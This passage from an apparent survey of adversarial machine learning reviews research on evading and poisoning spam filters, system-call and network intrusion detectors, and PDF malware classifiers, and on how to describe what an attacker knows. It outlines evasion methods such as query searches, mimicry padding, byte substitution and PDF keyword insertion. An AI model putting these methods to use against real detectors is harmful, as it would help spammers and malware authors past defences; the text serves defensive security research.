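Lowd and Meek ran an optimised version of this procedure against their two Hotmail filters. The attacker could change only the words on a list, a small part of each filter's 290,000 or so features. The list held either 23,000 words from an English dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. Every changed word counted equally. They did 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and list, and each run started from one legitimate message and one spam.

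| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the cheapest | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maxent, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maxent, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
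| Maxent, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The attacker never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words, well within the guarantee of 2. That minimum seems to be the best he could have done with his own word list, because disguises of 23 and 34 words could hardly both be within 14% of the same optimum. A smaller vocabulary can therefore require more changes without raising the ratio. Against naive Bayes, an attacker using the 1,000 common words changed about 50% more words than one using the full dictionary, but needed only a tenth of the queries. He would need to have seen the training mail to know which words were most common in it, but the random list worked just as well.

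The table excludes the runs in which the attacker found no sign witness for any feature, which were 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maxent runs. He could change only words in the body of the message, and in these runs other features determined the label. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually fix this by changing the subject line too, or by starting from a different pair of messages.

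Lowd and Meek's algorithm needed a median of 261,000 queries to disguise one message, while the Best-N attack used about 62,000 to find words that would get half of all the blocked spam through. They said they had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and that a spammer who knew something about email could manage with far fewer queries.

### Filters without weights

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended these results beyond linear filters in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010; journal version 2012). The paper covers any filter for which either the blocked messages or the passing ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. This includes linear filters and an anomaly detector that passes everything within a sphere around normal behaviour and blocks the rest.

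The attacker again knows the features, and he knows which family of classifiers the filter belongs to. He has one blocked message and one that passes, and can submit any point he likes. The training data and the learning method don't matter in this model, because he is attacking one fixed filter.

If the blocked set is convex, the attacker picks a cost, such as 4, and submits every message that has that cost and differs from his ideal spam in a single feature. With D features, each of which can go up or down, that makes 2D messages. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity implies that it also blocks every message in between, so no message with a cost of 4 or less will get through. If one of them passes, the minimum cost of getting through is at most 4. He then tries another cost between his two limits. If he knows at the start that the minimum is between 1 and 16 and wants to get within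 10% of it, five rounds are enough, which means at most 10,000 queries for 1,000 features.

Nelson and colleagues also describe a version that searches partway along one feature before checking the others. For L rounds, it takes on the order of L + √L·D queries, compared with L·D for Lowd and Meek's method. Any method needs at least D queries, and at least L, to guarantee success.

An attacker learns very little about a filter by sending messages and watching the result. Mapping a general convex decision boundary could take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. The attacker can still evade filters that are infeasible to copy.

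If the set of passing messages is convex, the one closest to the ideal spam may differ from it in many features at once, so checking single changes is not enough. In Nelson and colleagues' method, the attacker takes random walks inside the passing set and repeatedly cuts away a part that is too far from the ideal spam. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features, so 1,000 features would take around 10¹⁵. This polynomial growth counts as efficient, but no spammer could send that many messages.

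The cost function matters just as much. All these figures are for costs that add up feature by feature. If the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, no method can find a near-minimum-cost disguise with polynomially many queries. Nelson and colleagues' bound implies that getting within 10% of the minimum cost with 100 features can take more than 10³⁷ queries.

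In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) considered an attacker who tries to copy the filter by training on messages it has labelled. They proved that if the owner could learn the filter efficiently, the attacker can too. The attacker's task is in one respect easier, because the filter may only roughly separate spam from ordinary mail, but it fits its own labels perfectly. The guarantee applies to messages like the ones the attacker sampled. A spam message with an odd mixture of added words may be unlike any of them, so the copy could misclassify it even if it is accurate on typical messages.

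### Filters that don't sit still

Graham-Cumming thought active attacks were trivial to defeat, since the spammer learns nothing without feedback from bounce messages, mail-server errors or web bugs. Blocking this feedback works for a filter on one person's computer, but not for a public email service, where the spammer can open an account, send messages to it and look in the inbox.

The filter's owner could make its answers unreliable. Lowd and Meek argued that if the filter mislabels messages at random at a fixed rate, the attacker can send each test message several times and take the majority answer. More errors near the threshold might slow him down, but they could also reveal that he was close to it, and the filter would be deliberately mislabeling messages. Vorobeychik and Li studied a filter that switches at random between two classifiers. If the two disagree on 10% of messages and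 the filter uses each half the time, the attacker's best copy will fail to match the filter's answer 5% of the time. This defense requires classifiers that differ, and the more accurate both are, the less they can differ.

An operator may also notice the queries, but neither theory includes a penalty for this. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker is easy to spot because he searches outwards from the message he wants to send, but they leave covertness aside to find out how bad the best possible attack could be.

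Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They added good words to spam until it passed the filter or they had used 100 words. With First-N words, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam than before and maxent 99.8% less. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 further messages that included disguised spam. Afterwards the filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack, and the loss was at most 0.15% against Best-N words too.

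These results slightly overstate how well retraining works. Lowd and Meek chose how much weight to give the new examples by checking performance on the test mail, and their spammer kept using his old list of words. He could have queried the retrained filter and made a new list, using perhaps 3,000 or 4,000 messages if First-N still worked as well. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that the filter's owner would retrain faster than spammers could do this.

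Some of what a spammer learns lasts for months. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, compared the 100 most frequent tokens in spam from different months of 2006. On average, about 80 of them were also in the top 100 of another month. They used this stability to attack filters without any queries. They trained a copy of the filter SpamAssassin on public mail, looked up which words it scored as spammy, and replaced those with synonyms it scored as less spammy. In a few cases they disguised a letter instead. Of 100 spams from May 2007, the filter DSPAM missed 25 before these changes and 56 after, and Gmail missed 15 before and 23 after. The frequencies come from spam alone, so they do not show whether good words also last.

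Both theories also depend on the attacker knowing the features. In the Hotmail experiment he knew only some of them, and some runs had no witness, which can happen when the features he doesn't know decide the label. Nelson and colleagues note that the attacker in their model submits points in feature space, while a spammer can submit only emails. It is generally hard to construct an email that produces a given list of feature values. A modified PDF file must also still open and do its damage. Lowd and Meek's open questions included when an attacker could work out the features for himself.

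## What did attacks on intrusion and malware detectors take the attacker to know?

The early evasion attacks on intrusion detectors targeted anomaly detectors, a different kind of classifier from the spam filter. An anomaly detector learns only from harmless activity and raises an alarm when something differs too much from it. An attacker who can collect similar harmless activity therefore has much of what the detector learned from, without sending any test messages. For this reason, papers on these attacks say a lot about the harmless examples the attacker holds and little about weights.

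### Hiding a break-in among ordinary system calls

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) attacked pH, a detector that monitors the programs on one computer. A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file or send data. During training, pH essentially records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes. It then looks for runs missing from this record, and each mismatch among the last 128 calls doubles the delay it imposes on the program. For example, code that an attacker has injected into a mail program might open a file, listen on the network and start a new process in quick succession, which the mail program itself would never do.

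Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, because the source code of any popular product will leak, and that he knows the database of normal runs "mostly (or entirely)". They also assumed that he can take over a program without triggering an alarm, which is realistic for many break-ins because the takeover itself involves no system calls.

They defended the second assumption by pointing out that the same software behaves much the same on similarly configured machines. An attacker could collect databases from several such machines and keep only the runs that appear in all of them. His copy would lack some of the target's runs, which would leave him fewer sequences of calls to choose from. But he needs only one sequence that the detector accepts, and it accepts any sequence built entirely from runs in the target's database.

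The attack pads the malicious calls with harmless ones. pH ignores a call's arguments and whether it succeeded, so the attacker can try to open a file that doesn't exist, which does nothing but still makes pH record an "open". Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can be made harmless in this way.

Suppose a detector records runs of two calls instead of six, and the normal runs are read–write, write–open and open–close. An attacker who wants to read something and then open a file would produce read–open, which is abnormal. Adding a dummy write in between produces read–write and write–open, which are both in the detector's database.

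When the detector checks runs of six calls, a computer has to search for the padding. Wagner and Soto call the set of sequences the detector accepts A, and the set of padded versions of the attack M. A mimicry attack exists exactly when A ∩ M is not empty. Both sets can be written as finite-state machines (for A, the state is the last five calls), and a standard algorithm finds a member of the intersection if there is one. Their program took less than a second.

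They tried it on a published exploit for an FTP server. The exploit made 15 system calls, and the search found no way to hide it because three of those calls never occurred in the server's normal behaviour. They then changed the attack to add an administrator account to the password file instead of opening a command shell. This took eight calls, none of them among those three, and the program hid them among more than 120 dummy calls without a mismatch. The whole exercise took a few hours.

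Wagner and Soto confirmed the result with a stricter detector related to pH, but they did not build the finished exploit or run it against a protected machine. They also searched the database of their own test machine, so their attacker in effect had an exact copy. They acknowledged that they had not tested how well anyone could predict another machine's database, so their claim about what a real attacker would know is plausible but not demonstrated.

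Later detectors also recorded where in the program each system call came from. In 2005, *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, by Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, presented a technique for evading these extra checks.

### Matching the byte counts of ordinary traffic

In 2006, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, applied the idea to network traffic. A polymorphic attack changes its appearance every time, often by encrypting its code, so that no fixed signature matches it. But the encrypted code tends to contain bytes that are rare in normal traffic, and a detector called PAYL looks for this difference. For each packet length, PAYL records the average frequency of each byte value and how much that frequency varies. It scores a new packet by adding up the deviations from those averages, each divided by its usual variation, and raises an alarm if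 the score exceeds a threshold.

The attacker in Fogla and colleagues' paper controls a computer that already communicates with the target, and he can watch the normal traffic between the two. Kolesnikov's *Advanced Polymorphic Worms* had already described such traffic as a very good source of information for a worm's camouflage. The attacker also knows which detector protects the target and how it learns. He does not have its profile or its exact threshold, but he has a rough idea of how many false alarms operators tolerate. He can use the traffic as surrogate data and run the detector's learning algorithm on it to train a surrogate classifier, which the paper calls an artificial profile.

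He then replaces each byte of the attack code with one that is common in normal traffic, using a fixed table that pairs the most frequent bytes in one with the most frequent in the other. He includes a small decoder to reverse this on arrival, and pads the packet until its frequencies match the profile. For an exact match, the shortest possible length is

final length = δ × length of the substituted code

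where δ is the largest ratio, over all byte values, between a byte's frequency in the code and its frequency in normal traffic. Suppose the code is 100 bytes long and the most overused byte is "e", which makes up 20% of the code and 10% of normal traffic. Then δ is 2, and the attacker has to add 100 bytes of padding with no "e" in it.

For the test, Fogla and colleagues collected 15 days of web traffic to their department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, more than four million packets, and let the attacker learn from the last day's traffic. The attacker's profile of single bytes stabilized after 8 to 14 packets. The profile of byte pairs, for a more detailed version of PAYL, stabilized after 18 to 40.

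They compared the result with CLET, an older tool that pads attacks but does not substitute bytes. With packets of 1,460 bytes, the least suspicious attack from CLET scored 355 on single bytes. A blended attack spread over three such packets scored below 75, a threshold that would flag 10% of normal packets.

The attacker's sample was favourable. It came from the same network and fortnight as the detector's training data, and it covered traffic to the whole department, whereas the attacker in the scenario watches one connection. The experiment shows that very little data is enough when the sample is this favourable, but not how someone with traffic from elsewhere would fare.

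In theory, the attacker could evade the detector with a single normal packet, without knowing any averages. If his packet matches the normal packet's statistics perfectly, the detector must give both the same score, so his will pass unless the normal packet would have caused a false alarm.

Fogla and colleagues proved that finding a one-for-one byte substitution that produces only normal byte pairs is NP-complete, so an attacker may not be able to match normal pairs perfectly. They used a fast approximate method instead, and it worked nearly as well as the attack on single bytes. Normal packets also got high scores under the pair model, so PAYL needed a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

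The attacker also has to know which statistics to match. Fogla and colleagues suggested countering the attack by counting pairs of bytes a certain distance apart and choosing that distance at random before training. An attacker with plenty of normal traffic and a full description of the method would still have to guess the distance, which is something like a secret key in the feature set X. They reported only preliminary results for this countermeasure.

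### What a PDF detector counts

A PDF file starts with a short header, followed by a body of objects such as pages, fonts, images and pieces of JavaScript code. After the body, a cross-reference table lists where each object is, and a trailer at the end of the file gives the table's location. A program that displays the file reads the trailer first, then goes to the table and uses it to find the objects.

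Smutz and Stavrou (2012) introduced the online detector PDFrate in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*. It searches a PDF's raw bytes from beginning to end for certain patterns and turns them into 202 features, such as the file's size, the number of fonts, the length of the author's name, and how often "JavaScript" occurs. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, then classifies the file. The score is the share of trees that label it malicious. Smutz and Stavrou reported classification rates well above 99% on more than 5,000 malicious files and 100,000 harmless ones.

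Most of these features are side effects of an attack. One malicious file used in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) was only 2,726 bytes long. PDFrate's patterns matched three mentions of JavaScript in it, but no pages, fonts or images. An attacker can make such a file look harmless by adding what is missing. Šrndić and Laskov wrote extra keywords into the gap between the cross-reference table and the trailer, which PDFrate searches but a PDF reader skips. Inserting the text "obj obj" there in a file with five objects raises PDFrate's count to seven, and the document opens as before.

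Removing content from a malicious PDF is riskier than adding it, because the JavaScript may be the code that carries out the attack. Šrndić and Laskov's software could therefore raise 33 of PDFrate's features but not lower them. It could set another 35 freely, and nearly all of these describe metadata, such as the title or author. It lowered these values by adding text too. PDFrate tends to use the last author field in a file, so appending a three-letter name after a ten-letter one reduces the length it measures. Of the remaining 134 features, half were known but the software could not change them, and Smutz and Stavrou had not disclosed the other half.

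The features also depend on one another. Extra keywords make the file longer, which changes the relative position of everything in it. In one test, an attack algorithm called for an author's name of length zero with two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The author's name in the resulting file had eleven characters. The same algorithm called for a file size of −426,760 bytes.

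### Six features from harmless files

Smutz and Stavrou tested their detector, a random forest, against an attacker with partial knowledge. The attacker knows the six features that contribute most to the forest's decisions, and the mean and standard deviation of each among the harmless training files. He doesn't use the files themselves or the forest's trees.

Suppose harmless files contain 10 fonts on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the malicious file contains none. The attacker draws a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. If he gets 13, he sets the font count to 13. He can do the same for the other five features.

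The attacker knows the ranking from the trained model and the means and deviations of values in harmless files. He draws each value separately, so he may produce a combination that no real file would have.

The attack severely reduced the detector's accuracy. Smutz and Stavrou defended against it by altering some of the malicious training examples in the same way and retraining. Altering a small portion of the examples was enough to stop the attack. However, they changed the numbers in the feature vectors directly and did not produce any PDF files with those numbers.

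Šrndić and Laskov repeated Smutz and Stavrou's experiment with their own copy of the classifier, using the ten top-ranked features because these stood out from the rest. On feature vectors, accuracy fell about as much as it had in the original experiment. On real files, changing one or two features had some effect, but when they changed more, the side effects outweighed the intended changes and the attack failed.

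They could also change only five of the ten features, and their software could only increase them. These were the number of fonts, two counts of JavaScript keywords, and the counts of the keywords that open and close an object. Fewer mentions of JavaScript make a file look more harmless, so an attacker would want to lower the two JavaScript counts, which left three features he could change to his advantage.

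The retrained detector resisted the attack it had been trained on, but its accuracy fell below 10% against Šrndić and Laskov's own mimicry attack. That attack copies the values of all the changeable features at once from a real harmless file into the malicious file. It does this with 30 harmless files and keeps the version that scores best on a local classifier. When they retrained the detector on examples of the mimicry attack instead, its accuracy recovered.

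This second attacker used a different method and also knew more, since he had the original training files and the right algorithm. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of his method from the effect of his knowledge. It does show that the defence depends on predicting the attack, and Šrndić and Laskov considered such prediction unrealistic in practice.

### Starting from a harmless file

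Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, avoided most of these difficulties by working in the opposite direction and hiding malicious content inside a harmless PDF, which they called reverse mimicry. They tested it with real samples on several PDF detectors and reported that it easily defeated analysis of a file's structure. According to Šrndić and Laskov, it also worked against PDFrate in a small experiment.

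If an attacker adds two objects containing his code to a harmless report with 300 objects, 12 fonts and 40 pages, the file has 302 objects and the other counts hardly change. He doesn't need to remove anything, or to know which features the detector ranks highest or what their averages are, because the harmless file already has suitable values for every feature, including any that the designers kept secret.

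Adding code to a 40-page file takes no specific knowledge of the detector, but the attacker assumes that the detector classifies files mainly by their overall structure. The 40 pages around the added code would not hide it from a detector that examined what the code does.

An attacker who knows only what harmless data look like may change much more than necessary. For example, if he pastes "cheap mortgage" into a legitimate email that contains all four of the six-word filter's harmless words, the email gets through, but two of those words would have been enough.

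An anomaly detector such as PAYL learns only from harmless traffic, so an attacker who has similar traffic and knows the algorithm can reconstruct nearly everything about the detector except its threshold. A spam filter learns its weights partly from spam, so a spammer who has only an email that the filter accepts can't tell how much harmless text it takes to outweigh "cheap mortgage". If that email contained only "hello" and "regards", it would pass on its own but not with his spam added.

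## When did the attacker's knowledge become a list of separate items?

Early researchers described the attacker's knowledge in different terms. Lowd and Meek's spammer could send queries, Wagner and Soto's intruder had a database of normal system calls, and the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game knew the filter's probabilities. It is hard to say which of these attackers knew more, or how much worse any of them would have done with slightly less knowledge. The first general classification of attacks on learning systems didn't make this easier, because it had no category for the attacker's knowledge.

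### Three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks by three properties. Influence is whether the attacker alters the training (a causative attack) or not (an exploratory attack). Security violation is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern a few particular inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, in which any success is enough. An evasion attack is exploratory and violates integrity.

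Each axis has two options, giving eight kinds of attack, and no axis covers what the attacker knows. The definition of exploratory attacks does mention information, but as something the attacker tries to gain about the learner by probing it or studying it offline.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later sorted published attacks into the eight kinds. It grouped Wittel and Wu's spammer, who added words without any feedback, with Lowd and Meek's, who could query the filter as often as he liked.

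An attacker may be able to influence the training data without knowing what is in it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that an attacker usually can't access an existing training database but may be able to add to it, because websites and decoy computers often collect malware samples for training.

The 2006 paper discusses secrecy outside its classification of attacks. Barreno and colleagues assumed that everyone knows the learning algorithm, as is standard in security. They noted that a message such as "Request denied" gives an attacker feedback. An attacker who knows nothing about the type of decision boundary may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but a few well-chosen probes could be enough for one who knows the algorithm. They thought a designer might realistically hide the features of a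 system with few deployments. They were less sure about hiding the training data, since most attackers already know something about the problem.

The paper's one mathematical analysis gives the attacker complete knowledge. The detector accepts anything within a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its past data. The attacker wants it to accept a point outside the sphere, so he sends points that lie just on the edge, in the direction of his target. The detector accepts them, retrains on them and moves towards the target. If it starts with N ordinary data points, moving its centre by D radii takes at least

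N × (eᴰ − 1)

attack points. For 100 ordinary points and three radii, that is about 1,900.

The attacker can place his points so precisely because he knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state. An attacker who knows less needs at least as many points, so the bound holds for him too, but it doesn't show how many more he needs. Barreno and colleagues put this kind of question first among their open problems, asking whether all exploratory attacks are trivial for an attacker with full knowledge and which ones remain possible for an attacker with none.

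Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, turned this style of analysis into a general procedure. The analyst first specifies the learning model and the attacker's constraints, then computes the optimal attack and derives an upper limit on the damage. Laskov and Kloft applied the procedure to a detector that, like the sphere, measures distance from a centre and keeps retraining, and confirmed in experiments that their limits were tight. The analyst still has to decide what the attacker's constraints are.

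By 2010, Barreno and colleagues had also included the attacker's knowledge in their mathematical model. They described an attack as a procedure that takes the training data and the trained classifier as inputs. At the extreme, the attacker sees both completely, but he may see only some of the data, know only the classifier's family, or learn about the classifier through queries. They called the amount of information "setting specific" and preferred to overestimate the attacker when in doubt.

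### One email or the whole dictionary

Researchers first treated the attacker's knowledge as a matter of degree in work on poisoning. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied the attack on SpamBayes described earlier, in which the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words and waits for the filter to retrain on it. They represented the attacker's knowledge as a list giving, for each word, the probability that it will appear in the victim's next legitimate email.

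If the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail, he treats every possible email as equally likely. Adding a word to the attack never lowers the spam score of future mail, so his best choice is to include every possible word. In practice he uses a dictionary. If he knows exactly what the email will contain, the probabilities are 1 for its words and 0 for all others, and he needs to send only those words. Nelson and colleagues called this the focused attack. For example, someone who wants to block a competitor's bid could send spam containing the competitor's name and products.

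For the dictionary attack, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tried two word lists: an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. About 100 attack emails, or 1% of the training set size, were enough for the attack to work with either list, but the Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. However, 204 of the Usenet attack emails contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original training mail.

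The test of the focused attack used 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. The attacker guessed each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability that varied from run to run. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

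In these runs, only the attacker's knowledge changed, while his goal, the number of emails and the filter stayed the same. Comparing the dictionary attack with the focused attack shows the effect of knowledge less clearly, because the dictionary attack targets all of the victim's mail and the focused attack targets a single message.

The attacker's knowledge also determined which defence worked. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures how much each new message harms a small trial filter, and refuses to train on the harmful ones. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary email, the kind an ignorant attacker would send, and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not pick out the focused emails, because they affect how the filter treats a message that hasn't arrived yet.

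### Algorithm, features and data

In 2011, Huang and colleagues gave the attacker's knowledge its own section and divided it into three parts: the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. They followed Kerckhoffs's principle but warned that assuming an attacker knows everything may be unrealistic and can make a designer too pessimistic. They therefore wanted to measure how much each source of information helps the attacker.

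Huang and colleagues thought that designers should assume the attacker knows the algorithm, with the possible exception of a secret random component, such as a random starting state for training. But different starting states may still lead to the same classifier, in which case the secret protects nothing. They knew of no strong guarantees for this approach.

Features are easier to hide, particularly if they were built for one problem or selected by a program. But many designers use the same features, such as single words for classifying text. An attacker may also be able to approximate an unusual feature with a simpler one.

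The data is the part a designer can most reasonably assume to be secret, because many systems already protect their users' data for other reasons. Huang and colleagues include both the training data and the data the system classifies later in this category. Some of it may still reach the attacker. He knows the spam he has sent to the filter, he may be an insider, and he may know general facts such as which words are common in email or how long messages usually are.

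Huang and colleagues' second example of graded knowledge is an attack on a detector that monitors traffic on the 54 links of a network called Abilene. The detector learns the usual pattern of traffic and flags large departures from it, such as an attempt to overload a target. Before such an attempt, the attacker adds extra traffic, called chaff, so that the detector learns a distorted pattern. An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random, a locally informed attacker adjusts it to the current traffic on the link where he enters the network, and a globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, now and in the future. Nobody could have global knowledge, but they included it to find the limits of this kind of poisoning.

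The locally informed attacker raised his chance of escaping detection from 3.67% to 28% by adding chaff that increased average traffic on the links by 10%. The three levels differ in the attacker's resources as well as his knowledge, so a gap in success between them doesn't measure the value of knowledge alone.

The algorithm, features and data are inputs to training. Dividing the attacker's knowledge into these three items leaves out the trained weights and the answers to queries, which are available only after training. An attacker may steal the weights, or learn about them through queries, without seeing the data.

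### Five items

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli objected that earlier work had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively and mostly for one application at a time. They asked the designer to state what the attacker knows about each component of the classifier, which produced the list of five items introduced at the start.

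Biggio and colleagues filled in the list, which has one item for each step in building and running a classifier, for a spam filter, a login system that checks a user's face and fingerprint, and a network intrusion detector:

| Step | Item | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint login | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Training data | Irrelevant | Identity of the user to impersonate | Unknown |
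| Choosing features | Feature set | Known | Which traits the system checks | Known |
| Choosing an algorithm | Algorithm and kind of decision function | Known | Unknown | Knows that it learns only from normal traffic |
| Training | Parameters | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Operation | Feedback | Irrelevant | None | None |

The training data and feedback are irrelevant to the spammer because he already has the weights.

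Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to write all this down before testing. The usual test measures how well a classifier labels examples held back from the collected data, which assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. But an attacker will deliberately send something different. The designer has no examples of future attacks, so she has to simulate them, and the simulation depends on what she thinks the attacker knows.

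They called this a what-if analysis and contrasted it with waiting for attacks and then repairing the classifier, the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues had wanted to end. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that simulating attacks in advance doesn't cover aspects of the attacker that are unknown or change, but they expect it to make each new attack take more effort. Stating the assumptions first also makes it harder for a designer to look at the results and then choose an attacker her classifier happens to withstand.

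Together, the attacker's knowledge, goal and capability determine the best attack, and the designer then builds test data to match. In the data, each message is either altered or not, so the distribution of spam is a mixture:

p(x | spam) = p(x | spam, altered) × p(altered | spam) + p(x | spam, unaltered) × p(unaltered | spam)

For the spam filter, Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker alters all of her spam, so the second term is zero. The unaltered messages come from the collected data, and the altered ones come from a program that simulates the attack. The attacker's knowledge affects the test through this simulation.

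### What the three tests found

For the spam filter, Biggio and colleagues took 20,000 emails from a public collection in chronological order, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They compared two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words as features. The attacker knows the weights and may change up to a fixed number of words in each spam by adding good words or disguising bad ones. She goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring signs, and makes every change that lowers the score until she reaches her limit. If she were allowed two changes to "cheap mortgage" in the six-word filter, she would disguise "cheap" and add "meeting", lowering the score from 3.5 to −0.1.

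Without an attack, all eight classifiers performed about equally well. Under attack they differed a lot, and logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best. Every classifier failed completely once the attacker could change 30 to 50 words.

In the login system, the attacker knows much less. With its normal settings, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and one impostor in 1,000. Without knowing how the system combines the two checks, an impostor with a perfect copy of the user's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70% of the time. Biggio and colleagues admit that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. The impostor also has to obtain the user's fingerprint to copy it, which they count as part of her capability, not her knowledge.

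The attacker poisons the intrusion detector's training data by adding packets with the same byte frequencies as the intrusions she plans. The designer had to choose between two settings of the detector. The setting that did slightly better without an attack became the worse one when only about 1% of the training data came from the attacker, while the other setting's performance barely changed until her share exceeded 30%.

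### Changing one item at a time

Once the items are separate, a tester can change one of them, keep the attacker's goal and capability the same, and run the test again. Any difference in the results is then due to that item. Only the program that creates the attack samples has to change.

Biggio and colleagues varied the attacker's capability within each of these three tests, by changing more words, copying a different trait or poisoning more data. The three attackers also differ in knowledge, but they attack different systems in different ways, so the tests do not isolate the effect of knowledge. An experiment on malicious PDF files compared levels of knowledge directly, with one attacker who had perfect knowledge and another who had limited knowledge.

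They recommended logistic regression with 20,000 words for the spam filter because it held up best against an attacker who knows the weights, but it might not be the best choice against one who has to guess. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, giving the attacker feedback changed which filter was easier to beat, so a designer who tested against only one kind of attacker could have picked the wrong filter for the other.

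### Known, unknown and partly known

Few of the five items have only two possible answers. Feedback comes closest, since an attacker either sees the filter's responses or doesn't, but it also matters how many queries he can send and whether he sees a label or a score. The algorithm is also nearly a yes-or-no item, but the intrusion detector's attacker knows only that it learns from normal traffic, not which algorithm or settings it uses.

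An attacker can know the other three to varying degrees. They may have all of the training data, part of it, similar data from elsewhere, or only a rough idea of which words are common. They may know most but not all of the feature set, as with PDFrate. Knowledge of the parameters can also be partial. The random guesser in the six-word example knew only the signs of four weights, and Smutz and Stavrou's attacker knew which six features mattered most.

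Nelson and colleagues quantified partial knowledge by varying the share of words that the attacker guessed. But the words of an unsent email don't fit any of the five items, because the only data those items cover is training data. They do fit Huang and colleagues' broader category of data.

If each item were either known or unknown, there would be 32 possible attackers, but the items overlap, so six of these are effectively the same for evasion. Four of the six know the features, the algorithm and the weights, and differ only in whether they also have the training data or feedback, which gives them no further help. The other two lack the weights but have the data, the features and the algorithm, which are normally enough to rebuild the classifier. To measure how much knowing the weights helps an attacker, a tester therefore has to withhold something else as well, such as part of the training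 data.

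## What happened when researchers first varied the attacker's knowledge?

The PDF experiment that compared two levels of attacker knowledge grew out of a failed attack. Biggio and Roli (2017) recall in *Wild Patterns* that Šrndić and Laskov presented a PDF malware detector in 2013 and tried to evade it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the detector used a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between harmless and malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation for this robustness, but suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation of the features was too hard to invert.

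Biggio and Roli thought that the attack suited only linear classifiers. The methods of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues did not cover SVMs with curved boundaries or neural networks either. Biggio and Roli therefore designed an attack for curved boundaries and wrote it up with Šrndić and Laskov. In *Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) tested it with two attackers who had the same goal and could make the same changes but knew different things about the detector.

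### The two attackers

An attacker with perfect knowledge (PK) knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model, so she can calculate the score of any file herself.

The attacker with limited knowledge (LK) knows the features and the type of classifier, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects surrogate data, for instance by recording network traffic or gathering emails from another source, then trains a classifier of the same type on it and attacks that. Biggio and colleagues assume that her data come from the same distribution as the real training data. If she can query the target, they recommend training on the labels it returns instead of the true ones, because she wants to copy the target, including its mistakes.

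Biggio and colleagues report the same experiment in their 2014 chapter on SVMs, where they match these attackers to the five-item list. Neither the PK nor the LK attacker has the training data. The PK attacker doesn't need feedback. One kind of LK attacker can send queries, and the other can't and has to rely on the true labels.

Both attackers know the features and the learning algorithm, an assumption that the chapter defends on much the same grounds as Kerckhoffs's principle.

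### Following the slope

An SVM or neural network gives each file x a score g(x), and the detector labels the file malicious if the score reaches a threshold, which is zero here. Lowd and Meek's attacker looked for the cheapest change that gets past the filter. The attacker in this experiment has a fixed budget for changes and looks for the lowest score she can reach within it:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

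Here x⁰ is her original file, d measures how far she has changed it, and d_max is the budget. The lowest score gives her the widest safety margin. A tester can repeat the attack with larger budgets to see how quickly each classifier fails.

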